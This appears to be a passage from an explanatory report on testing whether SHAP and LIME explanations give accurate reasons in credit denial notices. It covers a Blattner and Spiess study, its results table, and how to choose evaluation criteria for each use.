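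For the notices, each tool had to explain 3,000 refusals by naming four features for each applicant. Nobody knew the correct answers, so Blattner and Spiess used two indirect tests. The first looks for other applicants with similar values on the four named features. If the model approves many of them, the explanation has probably missed something. The second improves the four features where possible and records how far the predicted risk falls. In Shanklin and colleagues' terms, the first test is closest to retained support and the second measures dependence.

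The table gives averages for the four tools that named the features with the largest positive SHAP values, for the three based on LIME, and for features chosen at random. The complex models are XGBoost and the larger network.

| Model and source of the four features | Similar applicants approved | Change in predicted risk | Refusals reversed by the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex models, SHAP | 4% | −4 points | 13% |
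| Complex models, LIME | 28% | +1 point | 3% |
| Complex models, random | 33% | 0 points | 2% |
| Logistic regression, SHAP | 9% | −7 points | 9% |
| Logistic regression, LIME | 18% | −12 points | 16% |
| Logistic regression, random | 27% | +1 point | 2% |

On the complex models, SHAP did clearly better than LIME on both tests, and LIME was hardly better than chance. Two other tools ranked features by the absolute size of their SHAP values, so their lists can include features that helped the applicant as well as those that counted against them. On the complex models, 15 to 24 percent of similar applicants were approved with these tools, far more than with the tools that used only positive values. This small programming choice therefore had a large effect on the results.

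On the logistic regression, SHAP looks better by the share of similar applicants approved, but LIME looks better by the fall in risk. A likely cause is that the two tests use different inputs. The first uses real applicants, whose other features vary along with the named ones, while the second changes four features and leaves the rest alone. Interactions can't explain the difference, since the regression has none on the log-odds scale. Results also varied widely between tools of the same type, so the averages don't prove that LIME suits regressions better.

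These figures can't show which model is easier to explain. On the first test, SHAP did better on the complex models than on the regression. But Blattner and Spiess picked the 3,000 applicants because XGBoost refused them. The regression may have approved some of these applicants, and their nearest neighbours would often be approved too. The second test has the opposite bias, because four features out of 44 usually matter more than four out of 652. The study was designed to compare tools and did not assess the value of a model that people can read directly.

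The four SHAP tools also agreed more on the regression, where any two lists of four features had 2.4 in common on average, compared with 1.8 for the complex models. Chance explains a little of this gap, since two random lists of four would share 0.36 features if drawn from the regression's 44 but only 0.02 if drawn from the complex models' 652. Grouping features by the kind of information they contain raised the overlap for the complex models to 2.25, which means many of the disagreements were between near-duplicates, such as different measures of delinquency.

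Changing the model had a larger effect than changing the tool. With these SHAP tools, the regression and XGBoost shared only about one in four named features for the same applicant. Both lists may be correct, but a lender that replaced its regression with the vendor's XGBoost model should expect to send many applicants different reasons.

Even the best tools seldom identified changes that would reverse a denial. Blattner and Spiess attribute this partly to the many small contributions in complex models, because a summary limited to four reasons then leaves more out. They also could not test the wording of the notices, because the credit bureau required them to hide some feature names from the companies. FinRegLab published a policy analysis from the same project, *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting*, in December 2023.

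### One general score or one for each use

Blattner and Spiess found that no tool was best at all three tasks they studied: writing notices, finding disparities between groups and managing model risk. They concluded that lenders must choose tools for a particular purpose. Shanklin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about metrics, because even a score that looks general depends on a prior decision about what an explanation claims.

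It is still reasonable to want a single score. A lender comparing five vendors needs a common measure, and a vendor allowed to choose its own criterion can pick the one that makes its explanations look best. Requiring vendors to justify their choice does not fully prevent this. Because the law does not specify how to treat interactions, two lenders with the same model could defend different notices to the same applicant.

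Averaging several criteria does not remove the choice either, because the result depends on the weights. In the example with four problems, subtracting the sufficiency score from the comprehensiveness score gives 0.32 for the notice that names delinquency and inquiries, and 0.09 for the one that names delinquency and utilisation. Counting comprehensiveness twice gives 0.81 and 0.90, so the second notice scores higher. The weights are harder to defend to an applicant than a plain question about the refusal.

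A better compromise is to agree on the criterion for each use before anyone sees the results, and apply it to every model. The denial notices alone may need two criteria. A dependence test, with marginally approved applicants as the reference, is the natural choice for helping applicants improve or correct their records. An examiner looking for undisclosed grounds would learn more from a test of retained support. If the named factors alone give a predicted risk of 0.27 when the full application scored almost 1.00, something else contributed heavily to the refusal, and the examiner should ask the lender what it was.
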